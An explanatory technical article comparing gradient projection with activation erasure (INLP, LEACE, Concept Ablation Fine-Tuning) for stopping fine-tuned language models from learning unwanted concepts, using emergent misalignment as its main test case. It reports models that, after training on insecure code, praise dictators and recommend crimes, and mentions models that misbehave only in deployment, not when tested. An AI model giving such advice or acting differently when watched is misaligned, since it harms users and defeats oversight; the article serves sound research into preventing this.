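# Projecting unwanted behaviors out of training gradients, compared with erasing them from activations

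## Three places to remove a behavior: activations, activation gradients and weight gradients

Fine-tuning trains an already trained neural network further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it one task, but the network often learns more than that. A language model fine-tuned on text by a malicious author can pick up the author's manner along with the skill, and then show that manner on subjects that aren't in the dataset. Developers can try to fix the data, or they can leave it alone and intervene inside the network. Activation erasure deletes the unwanted concept from the network's internal vectors, so the network must compute without it. Gradient projection instead removes the matching part of the training signal, so the network still computes as before but doesn't learn in that direction.

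Both methods use the same vector arithmetic but can give very different results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, completely prevented a broad form of misbehavior by erasing a few directions during fine-tuning, while projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients made no difference. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, projected weight gradients away from a direction found in another way, which reduced the same kind of misbehavior to zero. Understanding these results requires knowing what each operation changes in a single training step.

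### A training step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. This process is called the forward pass, and the vector a layer produces for a token is called an activation. The loss is a single number that measures how poorly the probabilities fit the training text.

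Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. At each layer, it uses the activation gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output) to compute the weight gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weight matrix) and the activation gradient for the layer below. An optimizer uses the weight gradients to make a small change to the weights that lowers the loss. If an experimenter deletes something from an activation gradient, it is also missing from the gradients that backpropagation computes from it further down, whereas a deletion from a weight gradient affects only one matrix.

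Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two features reduce the loss equally well, training gives no reason to prefer either. Training therefore doesn't favor acceptable ways of lowering the loss over unacceptable ones.

Most current language models are transformers, and the natural place to intervene in a transformer is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the running sum of a token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. Information that a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. An experimenter who edits the stream at some depth therefore edits everything that earlier layers pass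 to later ones, but a later layer can write the removed information back.

Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, instead of training the full weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each chosen matrix W and trains an addition to it, the product BA of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The rank, which is the number of columns in B, can be as low as one or two even where W has thousands of rows. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first. After training, the developer can add BA into W permanently. On GPT-3, adapting only two of the attention matrices per layer at rank 4 shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA reached the same loss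 as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that it covered all the layers.

LoRA also makes gradient projection convenient. Every output of BA is a combination of B's columns, so if those columns have no component along a direction, BA adds nothing along it. Nadaf applied the weight-gradient projection this way, by filtering the gradient of B.

### Concept directions and the projection formula

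Removing a concept by vector arithmetic requires a vector that represents it. Researchers usually assume that a concept or behavior varies along some direction in activation space, and they usually find that direction by subtracting average activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response, and averages the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each response. It then subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one for each prompt, averages the 50 differences and scales the result to length 1. When the concept is a character trait, researchers call such a direction a persona vector.

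The difference in average activations between two sets of text reflects every way the texts differ, including style and subject. Nadaf reduced this problem by running the model on the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept up to four directions per layer, in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions.

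Let v be a concept direction of length 1. The component of a vector x along v is (x·v)v, where x·v is the inner product, and projection subtracts it:

x − (x·v)v

With x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the result is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its inner product with v is zero, so a second projection would change nothing. The projection is the same as multiplying x by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. To remove several directions at once, one makes them orthogonal and of length 1, puts them in the columns of a matrix Q, and computes x − QQᵀx.

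The formula is the same whether x is an activation or a gradient, but the zero it leaves along v means different things. In a gradient, zero means that the loss does not push in that direction. In an activation, zero has no special meaning, because the residual stream has no natural origin. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* is a forum post that presents a method of erasing concepts during training. A commenter on the post pointed out that if a model's ordinary activations lie on the negative side of a misalignment direction, setting their component along that direction to zero moves them toward misalignment.

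### Emergent misalignment, the recurring test case

Most of the experiments that compare these methods try to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the holes as flaws such as SQL injection or overly permissive file settings, and nothing in the text mentioned them. The resulting models praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. In the standard scoring, a second model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and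 for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. They also found a direction in activation space that they could use to change this behavior. Adding a multiple of it to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. This is decent evidence that the misalignment lies at least partly along a direction that could be removed.

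Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code causes broader misbehavior because of how the data was made. The model that wrote the code was told to hide the flaws as a malicious actor would, so every example reflects both the coding task and a malicious author, and each training update pushes toward both. Betley and colleagues' control fits this explanation, since most of the broad misbehavior went away when the same code was presented as teaching material for a security course. The control gave a less clear result in Nadaf's runs on a model with 14 billion parameters, where the judge found 1.8 to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

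In this test of removal methods, experimenters treat writing insecure code as the ability to keep and general malice as the behavior to remove. Nobody wants either, but both are easy to measure. However, the rates of misalignment are low and depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues had reported. On the general-purpose model of the same size, LoRA at low rank produced 3.4% and full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. So a rate of zero counts as evidence for a removal method only if the same fine-tuning without it produces a rate well above zero.

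### One linear layer in numbers

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs computes y = Wx, where the rows of W are (1, 0) and (2, 1). For the input x = (1, 3), the output is y = (1, 5). Suppose also that backpropagation gives an output error of (2, 1). This is the activation gradient at y, and it means that a small increase in the first output would raise the loss twice as much as an equal increase in the second.

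The weight gradient is the outer product of the error and the input, so its first row is 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6) and its second row is 1 × (1, 3) = (1, 3). The layer below receives Wᵀ times the error, which is (4, 1). Suppose the first output carries the unwanted concept, so the direction to remove is (1, 0). The table compares the possible deletions. The last column gives the change in y for the same input after one plain gradient descent step on W with a step size of 0.01.

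| Deleted component | First row of weight gradient | Second row | Gradient passed down | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (−0.2, −0.1) |
| Output direction (1, 0), from the weight gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, −0.1) |
| Pairing of output (1, 0) with input (0, 1), from the weight gradient | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (−0.02, −0.1) |
| Direction (1, 0), from the activation gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, −0.1) |

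Removing the output direction zeroes the whole first row, so the layer can no longer change how it computes the concept from any input. Removing only the pairing zeroes a single entry, the 6, which linked the first output to the second input. In general, the pairing of an output direction u with an input direction v is the matrix uvᵀ, and removing it means subtracting (uᵀGv)uvᵀ from the weight gradient G. GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, works this way. Removing only the pairing takes less out of the gradient, but the first output still moves by a tenth of the original amount, because the first input is also active and its entry is untouched. If the two inputs usually occur together, the layer can learn much of the same behavior through the first input.

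Deleting the direction from the activation gradient gives this layer exactly the same weight gradient as deleting the output direction from the weight gradient directly, but the two methods pass different gradients to the layer below. With the weight-gradient version, the layer below still receives (4, 1), and half of the first component comes from the first output. That layer can therefore learn to produce inputs that shift the concept through W's existing weights. With the activation-gradient version, it receives (2, 1), which comes entirely from the second output. The first output may still drift as a side effect when the layers below change, but no gradient from the loss flows back through it at this point.

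### Why erasure acts twice

Activation erasure at the same place replaces the output (1, 5) with (0, 5). All the layers above then receive different inputs, so the predictions and the loss change, and the error propagated back is generally no longer (2, 1).

Something also happens to that error on its way down. Write h for the activation before erasure and h′ = Ph for the activation after it, with P = I − vvᵀ as before. A small change dh in h changes h′ by P dh. If g′ is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the loss changes by g′·(P dh), which equals (Pᵀg′)·dh. The gradient with respect to h is therefore Pᵀg′. Since P is its own transpose, this is

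g′ − (g′·v)v

and the gradient has gone through the same projection as the activation. Whatever the new error is in the example, its first component becomes zero, and so does the first row of the weight gradient. Nadaf's implementation relied on exactly this. A small function at each of three layers subtracted the unwanted component from the residual stream on every forward pass, and automatic differentiation took care of the backward pass without a further line of code.

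Erasure during training therefore changes the activations that the rest of the network uses and also blocks the gradient through the erased direction. Gradient projection at the activations only blocks the gradient. This difference affects the layers above as well as those below. A matrix that takes h′ as its input has a weight gradient equal to the error at its output times h′ᵀ. Because h′ has no component along v, this gradient doesn't train the matrix to read from v. Under gradient projection, the activation keeps its component along v, and the layers above can learn to depend on it more.

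### Blocking use and blocking new use

While erasure is active, the model cannot use the concept at that point in the network, whether it learned the concept in its original training or later. Gradient projection aims only to keep the model from learning new uses of the concept. In the example, the first row of W stays at (1, 0) and the layer still produces 1 for this input.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the narrower aim is the right one for fine-tuning. The problem is the link the dataset created between a task and a concept, and the pretrained model may need that concept for legitimate tasks. For example, Fel and colleagues note that a model has to recognize that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so a model without any representation of harm would be worse. They prefer a third approach, a reliance penalty, which is a term in the loss that penalizes the output's dependence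 on a concept while letting the concept stay encoded.

Gradient projection only restricts what fine-tuning changes, so it leaves in place any unwanted behavior the model already had. Erasure can suppress both old and new behaviors, but only while it is running. Nadaf removed the erasing functions before testing the model, and Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning also runs the finished model without them. The concept is then available again, and the only protection comes from what the weights learned while it was erased. A developer who wants the concept to stay unavailable in deployment has to keep erasing it there.

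## Erasing a concept from activations: procedure, guarantee and cost

Removing one direction from an activation takes a line of code, but a network can encode the same concept along several directions. Erasure methods differ in how they choose which directions to remove and in what they guarantee. Researchers developed most of them for fairness, to keep attributes such as gender out of hiring or lending decisions, and tested them on trained networks. Erasure during fine-tuning came later, and the earlier guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

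### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses vectors labeled for the concept to find the directions to remove. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero. For a label with two values, this subtracts the component along the weight vector. INLP then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label. Each round removes one dimension. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the developer can store the whole sequence as a single projection matrix.

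The first test was on word vectors, with 7,500 words each from the male-associated and female-associated ends of the vocabulary. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the fully processed vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

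INLP can also reduce accuracy on the wanted task. In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies, using the final activation of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They removed gender with 300 successive classifiers. This roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognized their true profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

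Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out only the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a theorem that explains why one projection can be enough. It covers linear predictors, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant, and convex losses, which include the usual cross-entropy. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem shows that this is true if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.

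One half of the proof shows that if the class means are all equal, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with the mean of its class can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss (Jensen's inequality). When the means are equal, this replacement makes every activation the same, so the predictor's output is constant. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero at that guess. This derivative is a nonzero multiple of the difference between the mean of one class and the mean of the rest, so that difference must also be zero.

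With two classes, projecting out the difference d between their means makes the means equal. The concept directions described earlier are differences of means, so projecting one out already gives linear guardedness on the activations averaged to find it. INLP needs more rounds because it projects out classifier weight vectors, which generally don't point along d.

The guarantee applies to loss and does not extend to accuracy. Suppose one coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one class and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both means are zero, but guessing the class from the coordinate's sign is right four times out of six.

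Many different projections make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ, and it rescales them so that they have the same variance in every direction. W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the rescaled activations correlate with the concept. With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

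r(x) = x − d [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Orthogonal projection also moves x along d, but by a different distance. LEACE accounts for the correlations between coordinates, so it can keep variation along d that other coordinates explain.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally likely points. The concept takes the value +1 or −1, the first coordinate is unrelated to it, and the second coordinate is the first plus the concept.

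| Concept | Activation | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d is (0, 2). Orthogonal projection deletes the second coordinate, whereas LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first. In both cases the two classes end up on the same points, but the mean squared change is 2 for orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

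LEACE can lengthen a vector, which orthogonal projection never does. In some layers of some models, Belrose and colleagues found that activations grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection, since any mixture of the two also makes the class means equal. If LEACE is left on during training, backpropagation applies a different matrix from the forward pass, because LEACE's matrix isn't symmetric. In the example, backpropagation turns a gradient (g₁, g₂) into (g₁ + g₂, 0). This removes the gradient's component along d but adds the second coordinate's gradient to the first.

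On the biographies, LEACE removed a single dimension from BERT's final activation, after which a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women narrowed from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so most of the improvement in fairness depended on keeping the old classifier.

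### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only linear predictors at one layer, on the distribution used to fit the eraser, in a network that is no longer being trained. A fine-tuned language model can violate all four assumptions.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested two of them on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. They used AUROC to measure how well a classifier could still detect an erased attribute. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. The linear classifiers beat chance because of estimation error, which grows with the number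 of dimensions. More data would reduce this error but would not stop the neural networks from detecting the attribute.

If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can recompute it from whatever remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, passed the changed activations to the second layer, fitted it again there, and so on. Fitting all layers on the original network and then applying all the edits at once can fail, because each edit changes the distribution that later layers receive.

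In an experiment on several language models, scrubbing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Pythia 6.9B's loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting each token only from its overall frequency. A model uses parts of speech in almost every prediction, so this is close to a worst case, and erasing a narrow character trait should increase the loss less. But the result shows that even precise erasure of a concept can greatly increase the loss if the model's predictions depend on that concept.

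Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues have since found cases where the covariance of the activations still contains information about the concept after LEACE.

### Readers with many outputs, and perfect erasure

Linear guardedness can fail even when the only nonlinear step after the erasure is picking the highest-scoring output. Suppose activations with the concept lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and activations without it lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so no linear predictor does better than a constant. A classifier with one output for each quadrant has scores that are linear in the activation, but its highest-scoring output reveals the quadrant, and therefore whether the concept is present.

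Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) generalized this example in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They proved that a classifier with enough outputs can reveal the concept almost completely when the concept is constant within each region formed by a set of linear boundaries. They also proved that a classifier with two outputs cannot leak the concept, but only for a simplified family of classifiers whose probabilities take just two values. In their experiments on the biographies, classifiers choosing among four to eight labels recovered nearly all the information about gender after a linear method had erased it.

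Those classifiers were trained specifically to leak gender, so the experiment shows that leakage is possible, not that it usually happens. It still undermines an argument that earlier work relied on, that erasing a concept just before a language model's final linear layer, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, keeps the concept out of the predictions.

Hiding a concept from every possible reader requires the erased activation to be statistically independent of that concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that the erased activation can then retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty that remains about the original activation X once the concept A is known. For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for each value of the concept. An activation carries two bits, one of which is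 the concept, so at most one bit can survive. Sending the first activation of each pair to one output and the second to another preserves that bit.

The bound assumes a finite set of possible activations, each of which occurs under only one value of the concept. The paper's method reaches the bound if the groups have the same probabilities in some order, as in the example, and loses more information otherwise. In tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but leaked the concept, while two older nonlinear methods hid the concept but squeezed the activations into a small region. The paper's method did better than all four, but it requires an estimate of each group's full distribution, which is hard to obtain in thousands of dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from all nonlinear readers without damaging the activations,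 unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be present in encrypted form. The bound also counts all bits equally, so the surviving bits may not be useful for the task.

### The cost when concept and task are correlated

Erasure lowers accuracy most when the unwanted concept predicts the wanted answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets by varying how often each sentiment came from speakers of African American English. When both dialects were equally common in each sentiment class, removing dialect with INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one dialect, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the original 84% came from using dialect as a shortcut, but after erasure the classifier also did worse than the one trained on balanced data.

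He and colleagues explain why with a medical example. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a standard treatment for that condition. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is higher by s for a collapsed lung and doesn't depend on the tube. Its average is then 0.77s higher among images with a tube. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so erasure has to lower the scores of images with a tube by 0.77s. A patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube then scores only 0.23s above a patient with neither.

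He and colleagues proved that if the task and the concept are associated, any erasure that linearly hides the concept both in the whole population and among examples with the same task label must also destroy the linear signal for the task. On the X-rays, LEACE cut the AUROC of a linear lung classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. A nonlinear classifier only dropped from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information was still present. Classifiers that were given the diagnosis could also still detect the tube, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

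Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, equalizes the means only among examples with the same diagnosis. It restored the linear lung classifier to 0.865. Within each diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, but the tube can still be predicted from the diagnosis itself. Its advantage over LEACE was small on the faces, where most attribute pairs were only weakly associated.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead keeps the equal-means requirement and also requires the projection to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label. Its method tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the task and the concept were strongly correlated. But He and colleagues found almost no difference from LEACE once they retrained the linear classifiers. The extra requirement therefore seems to help mainly when the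 developer keeps an existing classifier or restricts how the new one can fit.

For fine-tuning, this is another reason to take concept directions from comparisons that hold the task fixed, as Nadaf's does.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which applies erasure during training. CAFT doesn't need examples labeled for the concept. The experimenter looks for directions that fine-tuning uses, decides which are undesirable, and fine-tunes the model with those directions erased.

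The experimenters found candidate directions in two ways. The first was to fine-tune the model as usual, record how its activations differed from the original model's, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both methods used only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so the experimenters didn't need to know in advance which questions would bring out the misbehavior.

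People then interpreted the candidates by reading the passages that scored highest or lowest along each one. For models trained on insecure code, some directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets, and the experimenters chose these for erasure. They also tried having a language model interpret the candidates, which saved time but gave worse results. During the final fine-tuning run, they projected the chosen subspace out of the activations on every forward pass.

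In tests of emergent misalignment, CAFT with principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B. CAFT with sparse autoencoders also reduced the rate, but by less. Both models could still write insecure code. If Qwen's starting rate was near the 5 to 7% that others have measured on this model, an 18-fold reduction leaves about three misaligned answers in a thousand. Counts that small make the exact ratio uncertain, but the reduction is still large.

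Two controls support the result. To test whether erasure worked only by making the model learn less, Casademunt and colleagues compared CAFT with training on less of the insecure code. At the same level of insecure coding, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Erasing random directions, or the top-ranked directions without interpreting them, reduced misalignment less than erasing the directions people had chosen.

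The other tests were multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but the correct pronoun always matched the stereotype for the profession mentioned. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to answer. The test set reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would do worse than chance. In some cases, CAFT raised accuracy on this set from near 0% to near 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks. CAFT failed on a task that paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns, because the experimenters couldn't find directions that separated such similar concepts.

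Drake and Eberstadt later obtained smaller reductions by erasing a single persona direction throughout fine-tuning. Nadaf reports that their erasure lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% in a LoRA run, while erasing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. In a full fine-tuning run on a model with 32 billion parameters, their erasure lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Erasing one direction thus helped across different models and training methods, but a third to a half of the misalignment remained.

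Erasing a direction is also different from pushing activations away from it by a fixed amount. When Drake and Eberstadt applied a fixed push during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, probably because the weights learned to compensate for the push and the compensation remained after it ended. This was a single experiment, but it is a good reason to check that an implementation sets the component along the direction to zero rather than subtracting a constant.

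### Legitimate uses of the erased concept

The main objection to CAFT is that erasure blocks every use of a concept, including those the developer wants. If a company erases a direction for malicious intent while fine-tuning a customer service model, the model can't use that direction during training to tell fraudulent requests from honest ones, so it may learn to answer both the same way.

CAFT limits this loss of ability by erasing the concept only during training, so whatever the original model did with the concept can work again afterward. Casademunt and colleagues expect training examples of the right behavior to work better for emergent misalignment if a developer can write them. They designed CAFT for cases where such data isn't available, for instance because the model misbehaves only in deployment, never when the developer tests it. A developer in that position may reasonably accept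 some loss of ability.

Their experiments don't measure how large that loss is when the task needs the erased concept. A model can write insecure code without the directions for violence or illegal activity, and it can choose a grammatical pronoun without a stereotype about professions, so erasing those directions during training removed little that the tasks required. In the customer service example, the model would learn the new skill without any information from the erased direction, and restoring the direction afterward would not by itself teach the model to use it for that skill.

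## How a removed concept returns through correlated and nonlinear features

Projection works best when the unwanted concept has its own direction, separate from other features. If that direction overlaps with a useful feature, removing the concept also removes part of the feature. If the network keeps training after the removal, it can encode the concept again in a form the projection doesn't remove.

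### Overlap with a useful direction

Let v be the unwanted direction and u a useful one, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Projecting v out of u leaves u − 0.6v, whose squared length is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so u loses 36% of its squared length. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine, so it is 1% when the cosine is 0.1 and 81% when the cosine is 0.9.

A later layer that reads along u now gets 64% of its former signal. Subtracting (g·x)v instead of (v·x)v, where g = (v − 0.6u)/0.64, avoids this loss. Since g·v = 1 and g·u = 0, this oblique projection deletes v and leaves u unchanged. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* uses a projection of this type. But if the activations contain equal noise in every direction, the oblique projection makes both the useful signal and its noise 1.25 times as strong as the orthogonal projection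 does, so the signal is no easier to detect. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the method had almost no advantage over LEACE once they retrained the classifiers.

Projection also leaves part of a concept behind when the estimate of its direction is inaccurate. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, 19% of the concept's squared length remains, and a later layer can amplify it.

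### Directions taken from a classifier

Classifier weights are a common source of such errors. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied a classifier trained to detect a concept in activations where some coordinates carry the concept and others carry the task. They assumed a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They proved that even if the concept's own coordinates suffice for perfect accuracy, the classifier also puts weight on the task coordinates whenever these help separate the examples nearest the boundary.

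Four points are enough to show the effect. The first coordinate carries the task and the second carries the concept.

| Concept | Activation | After projecting out (1, 1)/√2 | After projecting out (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| +1 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) |

If a classifier uses only the second coordinate, the nearest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. The max-margin classifier weights both coordinates equally, which puts all four points at distance √2. Projecting out its direction merges the first two points and erases their task information, but the last two can still be used to predict the concept. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining direction and leave nothing. If the four points are equally common, the difference between the class means lies along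 (0, 1), and projecting that out removes the concept while keeping the task information. If the first two points are more common, the difference in means tilts toward the task, so projecting out the difference in means requires balanced data.

Kumar and colleagues first trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's predictions. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept. INLP reduced that classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%.

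Stopping INLP early was not a safe alternative. On artificial text where the concept and the label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall around the seventh projection. By then, adding or removing the concept in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before INLP started. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in these tests, so part of the damage may come from a mismatch between the classifier and the changed activations. A developer who edits a finished model is in the same situation.

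They found similar problems when they trained an encoder to defeat a concept classifier. Because the task features also predict the concept, the concept classifier can score the same whether or not the concept's own features remain. They recommend testing the task classifier instead, on examples where the usual correlation between concept and label doesn't hold. Their spuriousness score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the task classifier's accuracy on these examples and A* is the accuracy of a classifier trained without access to the correlation. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

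### Re-encoding in a two-layer network

A well-chosen direction solves this problem only for a network that is no longer being trained. If training continues with the projection in place, the concept can return along a direction the projection doesn't cover. This is called re-encoding. Fel and colleagues worked out how it happens in a two-layer linear network.

The input x consists of useful core features and one unwanted feature s. The first layer computes z = Wx, a fixed projection P = I − aaᵀ removes the direction a, and the output is ŷ = w·Pz. Initially, W maps s onto the direction a. The error on an example is δ = ŷ − y, and the loss is δ²/2.

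The gradient with respect to the projected activation is δw. Backpropagation through the projection turns this into δPw, and the weight gradient of W is the average of δPw times xᵀ. Under gradient descent, the column of W that writes s, here called W_s, therefore changes at the rate

dW_s/dt = −E[δs] Pw

where E stands for the average over examples. Because Pw has no component along a, the old encoding is frozen. Everything the column gains lies along Pw, the direction through which the output layer already reads the core features.

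The rate of re-encoding depends on E[δs], the correlation between the error and the unwanted feature. This correlation is zero in a fully trained network, but if the output included a term βs, the projection deletes that term and so adds −βs to the error. If s has variance 1 and is independent of the core features, E[δs] is −β, and the new encoding grows at the rate βPw. This rate doesn't depend on W_s, so re-encoding starts at the same rate even if the projection removed every trace of the concept.

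Suppose a network has one core feature c and an unwanted concept s, with activations z = (c, s), output weights w = (1, 2) and a target of c + 2s. Projecting out (0, 1) leaves an output of c, an error of −2s, and Pw = (1, 0). One training step with step size 0.1 changes W_s, the encoding of s, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). The output layer now receives c + 0.2s in its first coordinate, so its output depends on the concept again. In the projected activations, the concept lies along (1, 0), and projecting that out deletes the core feature too. In a wider network the deletion is only partial, but the new encoding still initially overlaps with useful features.

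In a simulation of the two-layer network, the correlation between the concept and one coordinate of the projected activation rose from 0.02 to 0.61. Projecting out a slightly wrong direction changed where this rise started but had little effect on its speed.

Short training can preserve some of the benefit if the core features partly predict the concept. The network first recovers most of its accuracy from the core features and only slowly becomes dependent on the concept again. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best point leaves 2% of the extra loss that the projection caused, while the output's dependence on the concept is 53% of what it was. Stopping early doesn't help if there is no correlation.

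### Residual networks and language models

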